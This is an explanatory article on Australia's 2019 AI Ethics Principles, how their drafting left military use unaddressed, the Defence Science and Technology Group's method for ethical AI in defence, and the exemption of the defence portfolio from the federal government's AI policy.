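# Australia's AI Ethics Principles and the Separate Rules for AI in Defence

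## The eight principles and their civilian scope

Australia's AI Ethics Principles are eight voluntary statements about how organisations should design, build and use artificial intelligence. The federal Department of Industry published them on 7 November 2019 for businesses and governments. They grew out of a discussion paper that did not cover military uses of AI. Defence scientists released a separate method for ethical AI in 2021, the government's general AI policy of 2024 exempted the defence portfolio, and the Department of Defence released its own AI policy settings in March 2026.

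The Department of Industry, which has changed its full name more than once, runs federal policy on industry and technology. Data61 is the digital arm of CSIRO, the national science agency. The Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG) is the research arm of the Department of Defence. The Digital Transformation Agency writes the rules for how federal agencies use digital technology, including the 2024 AI policy.

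Armed forces must also follow international humanitarian law, which civilian organisations rarely encounter. This law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs how parties to a conflict may fight. The rule of distinction requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and aim only at military targets. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage, and the rule of precautions requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians. In an Article 36 review, named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that requires it, a state determines whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances.

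### The discussion paper of April 2019

In April 2019 the department opened a public consultation on *Artificial Intelligence* (Dawson, Schleiger and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Data61. The paper drew largely on cases, including a Houston school district that used software to rate teachers and sometimes to fire them, and COMPAS, a tool used to advise American judges on who is likely to reoffend. It proposed eight principles and nine tools for applying them, from impact assessments to avenues of appeal.

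The paper states near the front that "Military applications are out of scope" and repeats in the introduction that it covers only civilian applications, but it gives no reason in either place. The exclusion applies to the armed forces but not to other coercive arms of the state, such as the police, whose use of facial recognition the paper discusses for several pages. None of the seven consultation questions mentions the exclusion, although the first asks whether anything is missing.

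Only one draft principle, "do no harm", repeated the limit in its own wording: "Civilian AI systems must not be designed to harm or deceive people". Without the word "civilian", the principle would also have ruled out guided missiles, which are designed to harm, and decoys, which are designed to deceive. The scope statement had already excluded such systems, but the word mattered for anyone who read the list of principles by itself, which is how most people read such lists.

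The draft also had a principle on legal compliance, which required an AI system to meet all relevant international and Australian obligations. This principle would have suited a military rather well because, for a weapon, those obligations would include international humanitarian law.

### From the draft to the final list

The department drew on more than 130 submissions and a series of roundtables, InnovationAus reported, before publishing the final list in November. The table compares the draft with the final principles as worded at launch, which Computerworld's *Banks, Telstra and Microsoft sign up for AI ethics ‘trial’* reproduced in full.

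| Draft, April 2019 | Final list, November 2019 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Generates net-benefits: benefits to people must exceed the costs | Human, social and environmental wellbeing: systems should benefit individuals, society and the environment | No weighing of benefits against costs |
| Do no harm: civilian systems must not be designed to harm or deceive | No successor | The department's notes on human-centred values keep a warning against deception |
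| Regulatory and legal compliance: systems must comply with international and Australian law | No successor | No general duty to obey the law |
| No counterpart | Human-centred values: systems should respect human rights, diversity and autonomy | New |
| Fairness: no unfair discrimination, with attention to training data | Fairness: no unfair discrimination; systems should be inclusive and accessible | Wider |
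| Privacy protection: keep private data confidential and prevent breaches | Privacy protection and security: respect privacy rights and secure data | Security joins the title |
| No counterpart | Reliability and safety: systems should operate reliably for their intended purpose | New |
| Transparency and explainability: people must learn when an algorithm affects them | Transparency and explainability: people should know when AI significantly affects them, and be able to find out when it is engaging with them | Higher threshold, plus a right to find out |
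| Contestability: an efficient process for challenging the use or output | Contestability: a timely process, open also to communities and groups | Wider |
| Accountability: those responsible should be identifiable and accountable for impacts | Accountability: the same for outcomes, with human oversight | Oversight added |

The verb changed too. Seven of the eight draft principles turned on "must", and the final ones say "should" throughout.

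The digital rights group Access Now objected mainly to the first draft principle, net benefit. Its *submission to the Department of Industry, Innovation and Science’s Paper Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argued that if net benefit comes before everything else, a gain for society can always outweigh an injury to an individual, whereas human rights law starts from the idea that some harms are never permissible. Access Now asked whether harm to welfare recipients would become acceptable because it saved other people money. It wanted a first principle under which no benefit could excuse a human rights violation. It also wanted "do no harm" to cover unintended harm as well as harmful design, and asked in passing why that principle applied only to civilian systems. It saw legal compliance as a condition to satisfy before discussing ethics.

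The University of Melbourne's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) raised a related doubt about net benefit, asking from whose perspective it would be judged. The university supported "do no harm" as it stood and thought it captured the point better than net benefit did. It also asked for attention to robustness, since tiny changes to an image that would not fool a person can fool a machine-learning system. It wanted four further principles, on consent, accessibility, enforceability and remedies.

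The final text partly meets both. It drops net benefit and adds a principle on human rights, though in second place. The department's explanation of that principle allows interference with certain rights where that is "reasonable, necessary and proportionate". The text covers accessibility under fairness and resilience to adversarial attack in the notes on security. The department removed legal compliance from the list, as Access Now had asked, but put no precondition in its place. Part of the new principle on human-centred values closely follows a passage in the European Commission's expert guidelines that Access Now had quoted as a model: AI should "augment, complement and empower human cognitive, social and cultural skills". The department could equally have taken the phrase from Access Now or directly from the guidelines.

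The department dropped the principle on harm, although Access Now wanted it strengthened and Melbourne wanted it kept. The remaining duty is to account for negative impacts and avoid "unreasonable safety risks". The department also left out consent, enforceability, and a phrase Access Now had singled out for praise, which made people accountable for an algorithm's impacts "even if the impacts are unintended".

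### What the final text leaves open about military use

So the word "civilian" disappeared because the sentence containing it was cut, which did not require anyone to decide that the principles should now apply to the armed forces. The final text, as now presented in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia's AI Ethics Principles* (2019), does not mention military use, defence or armed conflict, either to include or to exclude them. *Businesses ready to test AI ethics principles*, the launch statement by the responsible minister, Andrews, does not mention defence either.

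That silence can be read in two ways. The principles may cover Defence, because the department addressed them to "businesses and governments" without exception, and the Department of Defence is part of a government. Or they may cover only civilian AI, as their drafting history suggests. The list descends from a paper on civilian AI, and the Law Council of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) described the draft principles as meant for "non-military contexts". Defence had also hosted its own gathering on battlefield AI that year. The second reading seems stronger, but it is an inference from this history that a reader could not make from the final list alone.

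### What the principles require, and where military use strains them

Several of the eight principles would in themselves cause a defence force little trouble. *Reliability and safety* means that a system does what its makers intended, accurately and reproducibly, and that someone keeps testing and monitoring it. *Accountability* means that the people responsible for each phase of a system's life are identifiable, that they consider how much human control the use needs, and that systems with a significant impact on an individual's rights are open to external review. Armed forces already assign responsibility to named people, but external review is harder to reconcile with secrecy. *Fairness* rules out unfair discrimination and calls for consultation with the people a system may affect, which is simple enough for a recruitment tool but hard to picture for a targeting tool.

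*Human-centred values* is awkward to apply to armed conflict. The department says AI systems should not engage in deception, unfair manipulation or unjustified surveillance, but the law of armed conflict permits ruses such as camouflage and decoys. The word "civilian" in the draft kept the ban on deception from covering such cases, but the final text has no such limit. The allowance for "proportionate" interference with rights helps only partly, because proportionality in human rights law depends on whether a restriction goes further than its aim requires, which is a different test from weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

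The problem is clearest in the *wellbeing* principle. Throughout its life, an AI system should benefit individuals, society and the environment, and ideally "all human beings, including future generations". Its owners should identify and justify its objectives and account for effects outside their own organisation. Defence software that schedules aircraft maintenance can meet this standard. A system that helps select targets is meant to injure some people in order to protect others. Justifying it under the principle requires offsetting harm to one group against benefit to another, even if one argues that lawful defence benefits society as a whole and that "ideally" leaves room for exceptions. That reasoning was dropped along with the draft's net-benefit principle, so the draft would have been easier to apply to a weapon, despite Access Now's objections to it.

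The *privacy protection and security* principle has two parts. The security part, which covers finding vulnerabilities and considering adversarial attacks, would also suit defence systems. The privacy part assumes an organisation that holds data about people who have rights against it. The organisation should govern that data properly, anonymise it where appropriate, and check that the inferences it draws are sound. Military intelligence, however, has to gather data without the knowledge of the people concerned. Civilian rules already offered little protection in this area, as Access Now pointed out in 2019, because the Privacy Act does not cover most intelligence agencies.

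Under *transparency and explainability*, people should be able to understand when AI is significantly affecting them, and to find out when an AI system is engaging with them, however small the effect. (At launch the wording was that people should "know" when AI significantly affected them; the department has since changed it to "can understand".) Military use conflicts with this principle over disclosure to the public and to the people a system is used against, since no force will tell an opponent which of its sensors or weapons rely on AI. But the department also lists who needs transparency and why, and most of that list would apply to a military, including users, developers, operators, accident investigators, and those who need evidence in legal proceedings. Commanders also have good reason to want to know what a system is doing.

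Of the eight principles, *contestability* probably fits defence worst. When a system significantly affects a person, community, group or environment, there should be a timely process for challenging its use or outcomes. The department adds that a challenger needs sufficient access to the information available to the algorithm and the inferences drawn from it, and that vulnerable people deserve particular attention. This is ordinary administrative fairness when an algorithm passes over a soldier for promotion. But allowing a person marked as a target to challenge that decision before an attack would mean warning them and showing them the intelligence, and afterwards they may be dead. Survivors and relatives can still seek an investigation or compensation, but only after the harm. The text provides no substitute for cases where a challenge is impossible.

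### Voluntary from the start

The principles are voluntary. Andrews said they complement existing obligations and announced that National Australia Bank, Commonwealth Bank, Telstra, Microsoft and Flamingo AI would test them. All five were companies, although the department had also addressed the principles to governments.

Paul Shetler, who had run the Digital Transformation Office, immediately criticised the principles, telling InnovationAus that they were undefined "buzzwords" and a public relations exercise. He argued that no company would ever admit its product was bad for society, so a principle in favour of benefiting society changes nothing until it specifies what to do. The University of Melbourne had asked for enforcement and penalties where the framework touched on legal requirements, and Access Now had called ethics guidelines only a first step towards binding law. The consumer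 research body CPRC strongly supported a framework in its *Submission to Department of Industry, Innovation and Science* and asked for stronger consumer law alongside it.

Shetler was right about enforcement, but less clearly right that the list would have no effect, because other parts of government have used it. The Department of Finance's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) sets out a shared approach, based on the eight principles, for federal, state and territory governments to check their own AI systems. The Digital Transformation Agency also includes the principles among the frameworks that agencies should consider. Because other rules now build on the principles, whether they cover the military matters more than it did at their launch in 2019, when a force had the same legal duties whether or not it was covered.

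### The guidance of October 2025

Industry now has a successor to the principles, the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025), which the government published on 21 October 2025. It condenses the ten "guardrails" of a voluntary 2024 safety standard into six practices. Organisations should decide who is accountable, understand impacts and plan for them, measure and manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the guidance as an evolution of both the guardrails and the eight principles. Since an update on 2 December 2025, the department's page has referred to the principles in the past tense, as having "guided" businesses and governments. The department has not withdrawn them, and the National AI Centre presents the six practices as still aligned with them.

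The new guidance is far more concrete, which partly addresses Shetler's complaint. For instance, it turns contestability into an instruction to set up channels for people to report problems and question AI decisions, with stronger channels for more serious impacts. Human control becomes a set of points at which a person can pause, override, roll back or shut down a system. The aspiration to benefit all human beings has no equivalent among the six practices. Like the 2019 principles, the shorter version of the guidance, for organisations new to AI, does not mention military use.

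Binding rules may follow. In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced Australian Standards for AI, with legislation due in early 2027 (Sinha and Maguire, 2026, *Australian PM announces national AI framework, legislation expected in 2027*). The planned contents include mandatory energy and water requirements for large data centres and copyright protections for Australian creators, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*.

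## How the DSTG method adapts the principles to military use

A three-day workshop on ethical AI for defence opened in Canberra on 30 July 2019, after the Department of Industry had circulated its April draft of the principles and three months before it released the final version. The air force's Plan Jericho innovation programme ran the workshop with DSTG and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a research body for military robotics. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) turned the results into a set of questions and tools for AI projects in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which Defence released in February 2021.

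### The workshop

The 104 attendees came from 45 organisations, including the armed services, weapons manufacturers, universities, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Data61, which had written the April draft. The Department of Industry is not on the attendance list. Eight groups each discussed one area of military AI, from the use of force to personnel management. The organisers left out command because it overlapped with all the other areas. They admit that this was "somewhat controversial", given the evidence that AI would affect command most. In one session they asked the groups to look for evidence against civilian AI principles and consider whether military conditions made those principles less useful or less valid.

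Participants could use an online platform called BetterBeliefs to enter hypotheses, which were simple claims about what people ought to do or may do with AI. They could then add evidence for or against a hypothesis, rate other people's evidence and vote. Only 56 of the 104 participants used the platform, and by the end of August they had produced 84 hypotheses, 227 pieces of evidence and 964 votes. Devitt, the lead author, had helped design BetterBeliefs and was chief executive of the company that licensed it. She disclosed this interest to participants, and Defence used the platform free of charge.

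A hypothesis had to pass four thresholds to count:

- a weight-of-evidence score above 7, on a scale with no upper limit
- agreement from more than 80 per cent of the people who voted on it
- more than two items of evidence
- more than 11 contributors

The average hypothesis drew fewer than twelve votes, so the last threshold alone probably removed many of them. In the evidence score, refuting evidence cancelled supporting evidence, so a contentious claim ended up near zero and dropped out, even if people had a lot to say about it. This is a reasonable way to find out what participants agree on, but a project manager probably needs more help with questions that informed people disagree on. Devitt and colleagues call the data "patchy" and suggest the discarded hypotheses for further study.

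The authors then combined the surviving hypotheses with advice from Defence stakeholders and existing ethical frameworks, and sorted the result into twenty topics. It is hard to tell how much of this came from the participants, because the organisers had added hypotheses to the platform beforehand, adapted from *Ethically Aligned Design*, a code from the engineering body IEEE. Several of the final topics, such as effectiveness and transparency, have the same names as principles in that code.

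### Five questions instead of a list of principles

Attendees had noticed that existing sets of AI principles rested on different justifications and could contradict one another. They thought principles would achieve little without a clear method and some governance to support them. Devitt and colleagues therefore grouped the twenty topics under five "facets", each with a question for a project team to answer, instead of writing another list of principles.

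*Responsibility* concerns who is responsible for AI. Commanders answer for what their forces do, but it is fair to hold them responsible only if they understand the systems they use. Programmers, buyers and the operator may also share responsibility for a decision. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* warns of "moral crumple zones", the researcher M. C. Elish's term for cases where the human operator takes the blame for the failure of a whole system.

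*Governance* concerns how people control AI. For weapons, the DSTG method relies on Australia's existing "system of control", which has nine stages running from the legal framework through design, testing and training to evaluation after the action. The method does not require a human decision at every point, because some defensive countermeasures have to react faster than a person can. Transparency also has a different meaning here. The civilian principle is about people finding out that AI affects them, whereas the DSTG method is mainly concerned with the operator's awareness of what the machine is doing and is going to do. The paper cautions that too much transparency can overload the operator.

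*Trust* covers how people can trust AI, including safety, testing, foreign suppliers, hidden back doors and misuse. It also covers Article 36 reviews, because a system that learns its own solutions is difficult to test in advance. Some participants wanted to keep the civilian rule against unfair discrimination. The same passage includes a reminder to developers that the law of war requires a different kind of discrimination, between combatants and non-combatants.

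*Law* covers how Defence can use AI lawfully, but it has only two topics. The first is recognising protected symbols and surrender. A weapon might detect a red cross and divert its own strike, though an enemy could exploit this by putting a red cross on a military vehicle. The second is de-escalation, which is hardly a legal topic. Its main example is President Trump's decision in June 2019 to call off a strike on Iran that the authors describe as legal.

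*Traceability* concerns how Defence records what AI does. After a bad outcome, an organisation should be able to "rewind" the decision to see what happened. Federal law already requires departments to keep records of certain decisions. Devitt and colleagues want the data, training and decision models behind every system to be open to government audit and, where appropriate, to the public.

### Where the eight principles went

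An appendix to the method pairs each of the eight civilian principles with a facet. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) later gave a second comparison, which moved two of the principles to different facets.

| Civilian principle | Facet in the DSTG method | Facet in Devitt and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Human, social and environmental wellbeing | Responsibility | Responsibility |
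| Human-centred values | Responsibility | Responsibility |
| Fairness | Trust | Trust |
| Privacy protection and security | Trust | Trust |
| Reliability and safety | Trust | Trust |
| Transparency and explainability | Governance | Governance |
| Contestability | Trust | Governance |
| Accountability | Traceability | Governance |
| No equivalent | Law | Law; also traceability, as "implied" |

A principle's inclusion in this table does not mean that Defence projects have to follow it. Wellbeing, for example, is listed beside responsibility, but the two topics under responsibility are education and command, and neither discussion covers whether a system benefits society or the environment, so in practice the method omits the wellbeing principle. In contrast, the authors quote the reliability and safety principle directly and discuss at length how to test for it.

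The DSTG method lists Law as having "no equivalent" only because it uses the final list of principles. The April draft, which was current when the workshop met, had a counterpart in its principle on legal compliance, which was later dropped. The method's more substantial point is that the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity have no direct civilian equivalent, though the dropped principle would have covered those too.

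Two principles are placed differently in the two documents, even though Devitt is the lead author of both, which shows how loose the mapping is. The placement of accountability has practical consequences, because under traceability it largely means keeping records, whereas under governance it concerns who controls the system and who answers for it.

Devitt and Copeland conclude that Australia's commitments to civilian AI principles "do not provide military guidance or governance". They find considerable overlap on responsibility and trust, but gaps where armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh proportionality and control weapons. They argue that Defence's 2021 data strategy did not fill these gaps because it based its planned ethics guidelines on codes for academic research, which give no guidance on developing military AI. They want Defence to adopt a policy that sets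 out its legal and ethical requirements and applies them from the start of a purchase, so that companies can design for them.

Devitt and Copeland's conclusion is right about weapons but probably too strong for the rest of Defence. They themselves worry that algorithms might disadvantage women in promotions or postings, a concern the fairness principle already addresses.

### Contesting decisions and seeing one's own data

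The method explicitly departs from civilian practice, or at least raises the possibility, in two places. One is contestability. After restating the civilian principle, Devitt and colleagues report that participants wanted Defence to consider how people "could or should" contest the use of AI in military decision-making, and to tell the Australian public about any differences from civilian practice.

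The words "within military decision-making" change the principle considerably. The civilian version is for the person, community or group that a system affects. Inside the military, a challenge might come from a legal adviser who doubts a target or an officer who thinks a recommendation is wrong. That could be a valuable safeguard, and it can operate before an attack, but it gives the person targeted no right to challenge the decision. The authors do not say who may challenge a decision, how quickly, or with what result, though elsewhere they record a wish for citizens to understand AI systems well enough to challenge them. If Defence adopted the promise of a public explanation, outsiders could at least hold it to that.

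The method also departs from the principles on access to personal data. Participants noted that national defence sometimes requires Defence to keep information from the people it describes. They were concerned about Defence's own staff, whose postings, promotions and discipline AI might influence. In their example, a program with access to both anonymous staff surveys and demographic records could identify who had written a negative comment. They wondered whether what the organisation learned was worth that risk, but did not reach an answer. The passage does not discuss foreigners or civilians whose data a military might collect, although they have far less say than a serving officer.

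### Three draft tools

The method has three tools for putting the questions to work. A team begins with the checklist, which has six steps:

1. Describe the military context in which the AI will operate.
2. Explain the types of decision it supports.
3. Explain how it works with human operators, and what protects it against misuse.
4. Explain which ethical frameworks the project uses.
5. Employ subject experts to guide development.
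6. Employ suitable techniques to verify and validate the system.

The team then fills in a risk matrix. Each row lists an activity, the ethical issue it addresses, the level of risk, the planned actions, a timeline, the intended outcome, the person responsible and the current status. In the worked example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, the risk is "high", and the action is to measure the bias and reduce it over two quarters. The matrix makes it difficult to leave a known problem without someone responsible for it. However, the risk column is for the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody deals with the issue, and the sample outcome is less risk to the project, for instance through more support from stakeholders. A team could complete the matrix correctly without estimating how badly the system might hurt someone.

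Larger programmes would also need a Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, or LEAPP, once their ethical risk passed "a certain threshold", which the paper does not specify. The contractor would write the plan, which would cover the checklist's topics in more detail, set milestones for legal and ethical tests, explain how the contractor supervises subcontractors, and describe the methods used to answer the five facet questions. Defence could use the plan in its own preparations, including Article 36 reviews. The LEAPP has the most potential force of the three tools because a contract can oblige a company to deliver it.

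All three were drafts. Devitt and colleagues say they were under internal review, and that Defence and industry would comment on the LEAPP template before Defence considered it for contracts. The template has a row of Xs in place of the document number for an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI". The cover carries a disclaimer that the work "does not represent an official position of Defence".

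### A trial on an imagined command system

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) was the first formal application of the method. It examines a command system that did not yet exist, in which AI helps one operator manage many uncrewed vehicles. The system was modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. The operator calls a "play", such as searching an area, and the software proposes a vehicle and a plan. The software carries out some routine tasks by itself. Another module takes the operator through nine required steps before a weapon release. In a 2018 exercise, one person managed 17 vehicles, which would otherwise take 68 people at about four per vehicle. Defence Science and Technology Group's *Ethical AI within Defence* (2022) gives the figure as 86, presumably by swapping the digits.

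The study team read the documentation, interviewed specialists and watched a demonstration. They then went through each of the twenty topics and wrote seven scenarios in which something goes ethically wrong, but they did not test the scenarios. They adapted the checklist and did not use the risk matrix or the LEAPP, so the trial tested the questions much more than the tools. The work ran from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021 with one full-time worker. Devitt and Shanahan, who co-wrote the study, were also among the specialists interviewed.

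Gaetjens and colleagues found gaps in three areas of Defence policy:

- **Accountability.** Defence needed a framework for when operators and commanders answer for decisions made by or with AI. A future system might hide information from an operator under stress to help them concentrate, for example, and the hidden item might turn out to be vital. It is unclear whether the operator should then take the blame.
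- **Training.** Operators and commanders needed to know how a system reaches its recommendations and when to distrust them. Developers needed to know when their military colleagues would be held responsible for what the system did.
- **Data.** Defence needed a policy on collecting, processing, storing and using data for AI, since errors and bias in data are often invisible to the user.

The team calls these "critical policy gaps" in the summary, but it had no time to examine Defence's existing policies properly and acknowledges in the body of the study that some may already cover these issues. The findings are therefore better evidence of what such a system would require than of what Defence lacked.

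The team judged the method comprehensive and effective overall but suggested many improvements. They wanted a glossary, a guidebook for the tools and a clearer link between the tools and the facets. They thought the law facet should cover more than symbols, surrender and de-escalation, that accountability should mean more than record-keeping, and that contestability deserved its own topic. These are significant concessions because the team included the method's lead author. They also concern the points where the method differed most from the civilian list.

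### Athena AI

Athena AI, an Australian firm, has used more of the method on a real product. Its software identifies people and objects that forces must not attack, including non-combatants, the wounded, people surrendering and sites with protected symbols, and alerts the operator. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it. A former military lawyer wrote scenarios of difficult targeting decisions. Ethicists, lawyers and human-factors specialists turned the rules into a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also keeps an ethical risk matrix and checks it at each project milestone.

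This shows that a small company can do the work, but not that the method makes a weapon system safer. The paper gives no results on how often the software misses a civilian or a red cross, and independent evaluation was still under way. The case is also partly circular, because Athena AI's ethical workshops began before the method existed and some of the project's practices went into the method. Bornstein works for the company, and Devitt and Scholz helped write both the method and the paper.

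### Outside assessments and official status

The method drew both praise and criticism outside Australia. *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, places Australia and France as the American allies with the most elaborate public views, but notes that these are not necessarily official policy. Devitt and Copeland quote its author, Zoe Stanley-Lockman, as calling the method the clearest statement of defence AI ethics "among the Indo-Pacific allies". It had few rivals there, however, because Japan and South Korea had published no views.

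Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) are more critical in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, objecting that the method does not show how to derive ethical requirements from the facets. It also leaves out the wider governance needed for consistent results across projects, so the people accountable for a system do not get the specific guidance they need. They treat the facets as principles, which Devitt and colleagues had tried to avoid, but the objection also applies if the facets are read as questions. Attendees had rejected a new list of principles partly because principles conflict. A contractor who must choose between explaining a system fully and keeping its operator fast enough to survive faces the same conflict, and the method has no rule for resolving it. Devitt and colleagues said they would leave that to later policy, which is perhaps reasonable for a workshop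 report.

Defence appears never to have made the method mandatory. When it released the document, the Australian Department of Defence (2021) presented it as support for the "potential development" of policy, and an air force commander suggested trying the tools on projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft. Devitt and Copeland, writing no earlier than March 2022, state that Australia had adopted no ethics framework specifically for AI in Defence. In June 2022 the Defence Science and Technology Group still called the method "a research publication". Roberson and colleagues argued the same year that wider use would require mandates, for instance in the rules for buying and testing equipment. Companies could follow the method voluntarily, as Athena AI did. Defence did not release its own policy settings until March 2026.

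## How whole-of-government AI policy exempts Defence

The DSTG method was optional for military project teams, but most of the federal government had to follow the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government from 1 September 2024. It is an administrative policy, not an Act of Parliament. The Digital Transformation Agency (2024) applied it to all non-corporate Commonwealth entities (departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth) except the defence portfolio and the intelligence community. The agency only encourages corporate Commonwealth entities such as CSIRO, which have a separate legal identity, to follow the policy.

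### The duties of 2024

Agencies initially had two main duties. Each had 90 days to nominate an accountable official, who is responsible for carrying out the policy and tells the Digital Transformation Agency about new high-risk uses of AI. Each also had to publish a transparency statement about its approach to AI and review that statement every year.

Six months after the 2025 deadline for publishing AI transparency statements, Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency* found easily identifiable statements for only 29 of 224 agencies. A deeper search produced 101 links, a compliance rate of about 45 per cent. That figure probably understates compliance, because the 224 included defence, intelligence and corporate bodies that had no duty to publish.

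The 2024 policy drew only loosely on the eight principles and arranged its requirements under its own framework, "enable, engage and evolve". Academics led by Kimberlee Weatherall of ADM+S, a research centre on automated decision-making, told a parliamentary inquiry that this framework did not align with the principles. They also called the policy "extraordinarily limited in what it requires" (Campbell 2025, *ADM+S Submission cited in new Parliament report*). An agency could probably have met its main duties that year without checking any system against the principles, so the exemption may have spared Defence little at first.

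### Two exemptions with different shapes

The defence exemption covers "the use of AI in the defence portfolio". A portfolio is the group of departments and agencies that answer to the same minister or ministers, so the exemption depends on which part of government uses AI, not on what it uses AI for.

The intelligence exemption covers the national intelligence community, as defined in the Office of National Intelligence Act 2018. The policy exempts seven agencies entirely, including the domestic security service ASIO and the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles signals intelligence and cyber security. It exempts only the "intelligence role and functions" of four other bodies: the Australian Federal Police, the financial crime agency AUSTRAC, the Department of Home Affairs and the Department of Defence.

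The federal police must apply the policy to all their AI use except intelligence work. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI transparency statements*, a central list last updated on 26 March 2026, includes the police and AUSTRAC among the agencies that must publish a statement. It also includes the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, which oversees agencies that are exempt from the policy. Defence appears only under the heading for voluntary statements.

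Naming the Department of Defence among the four mixed bodies is redundant, since the defence exemption already covers all of its AI. But it shows that the drafters had a narrower exemption available and used it for the police. That exemption alone would not have been enough for Defence, because it would have left weapons under the policy. Defence would also have needed an exemption for military operations, but not for its payroll office.

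Defence and the intelligence agencies may voluntarily adopt elements of the policy where they can do so "without compromising national security capabilities or interests". The provision adds little, since they could follow good practice without it. It does not require them to consider which elements they could adopt, or to explain why they have adopted none.

### What falls outside along with weapons

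If a civilian department and the Department of Defence buy the same software for ranking job applicants, only the civilian department has to assess it under the current policy, even though the applicants may be the same people. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Related frameworks for AI* names recruitment among the areas that call for particular care. The Department of Defence also has no duty under the policy to assess payroll software or a chatbot that answers questions about leave.

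Defence's own rules have covered its office software since March 2026. The Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) apply to "both warfighting and enabling functions". For the eighteen months before March 2026, the general policy did not cover this software and Defence had not released a replacement.

The Defence portfolio also includes the Department of Veterans' Affairs, which decides claims from people who have left the forces and runs no military operations. It has chosen to follow the policy even though it is exempt. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* reports that it meets the policy's mandatory requirements and does not mention the exemption. The department named an accountable official in October 2024, within the 90-day deadline set for other agencies.

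The statement is fairly specific about how the department uses AI. One tool extracts information from emails to help staff sort claims, and another interprets what clients write in online forms. A pilot with the veterans' organisation RSL Queensland uses AI to find and organise relevant material in the claim documents of clients who give informed consent. The department says it "does not and will not use AI to make decisions", and that trained staff still decide every claim.

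Two other bodies that serve military personnel have published statements. The Defence and Veterans' Service Commission's *AI Transparency Statement* dates from January 2026, and Defence Housing Australia's *Artificial intelligence (AI) transparency* promises fairness, security and transparency in its AI projects. As a corporate entity, Defence Housing Australia would not have had to publish a statement even without the defence exemption. The Department of Defence's web page on AI sets out general commitments but does not list what the department uses AI for.

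Voluntary adoption has therefore worked in the areas closest to ordinary public administration. These bodies already do much of what the policy requires, so making it mandatory for them would probably add little work. However, a veteran whose claim passes through one of these tools relies on the department choosing to keep providing protections that a welfare claimant gets under a mandatory policy.

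### Version 2.0

The current version of the policy is 2.0, which the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) brought into effect on 15 December 2025. The APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, a resource page for public servants, still presented it as current in July 2026. Version 2.0 requires much more of agencies than the 2024 version did.

| Duty | From September 2024 | Under version 2.0 |
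|---|---|---|
| Accountable official | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Public transparency statement | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Report high-risk uses to the Digital Transformation Agency | Mandatory | Mandatory, with oversight by a board or senior executive and a review at least every 12 months |
| AI training for all staff | Strongly recommended | Mandatory by mid-December 2026 |
| Strategic position on adopting AI | Not mandatory | Mandatory by 15 June 2026 |
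| A responsible owner and a register entry for each use in scope | Not mandatory | Mandatory by mid-December 2026 |
| Ways for staff and the public to report safety concerns, and a process for incidents | Not mandatory | Mandatory by mid-December 2026 |
| Impact assessment for each use in scope | Not mandatory | New uses by mid-December 2026, existing ones by 30 April 2027 |

A use is in scope if, for example, its failure could cause more than insignificant harm or if it will materially influence administrative decisions about people. Agencies must share their registers with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months under its *Strategy and oversight*.

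The new version also gives the eight principles a specific role. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Preparedness and operations* requires agencies to have a way to communicate the principles to staff who design or introduce AI. The impact assessment then checks each use of AI against the principles, including fairness, privacy and human-centred values. This partly answers Weatherall and her colleagues.

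Version 2.0 kept the exemptions for the defence portfolio and the national intelligence community the same in substance. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) described them as consistent with the first version, and the list of intelligence bodies and the sentence on voluntary adoption are word for word the same as in 2024. But version 2.0 is much more demanding, so the same exemptions now excuse Defence from more requirements. In 2024 Defence did not have to name an official, publish a statement or report high-risk uses. Under version 2.0 it also does not have to assess its personnel software against the eight principles or share a register of its AI uses with an agency outside the portfolio.

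### The case for exempting Defence

The policy gives no reason for the exemptions beyond the heading "National security carveouts". Civilian rules would suit weapons badly, though, and international humanitarian law and Article 36 reviews are better ways to assess them. Version 2.0 defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to consequences such as injury or damage to property. Every guided missile strike on a lawful target would therefore count as an incident, and a senior executive or governance body would have to oversee the "remediation".

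Another argument for the exemption is operational need. The Strategist's *Australian Defence AI policy risks writing modern EW out of the force* (2026) warns that even Defence's own AI rules could hold back electronic warfare (EW), which includes finding and disrupting the radio links that control drones. It cites a 2025 exercise in Estonia where about ten operators with cheap drones put two NATO battalions out of action in half a day. AI-enabled systems that could have countered the drones were missing or inadequate. If Defence's own rules can be too slow for this kind of fighting, rules written for civilian agencies such as the tax office would presumably be worse. This is a good argument for exempting jamming equipment, but it doesn't apply to software that ranks job applicants.

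The need for secrecy extends to office work. A register of Defence's AI systems, with an owner and a risk rating for each, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and sharing it every six months would create another copy to protect. Some routine systems are also sensitive. Maintenance software can show how many aircraft are fit to fly, and a rostering tool can show which units are about to deploy.

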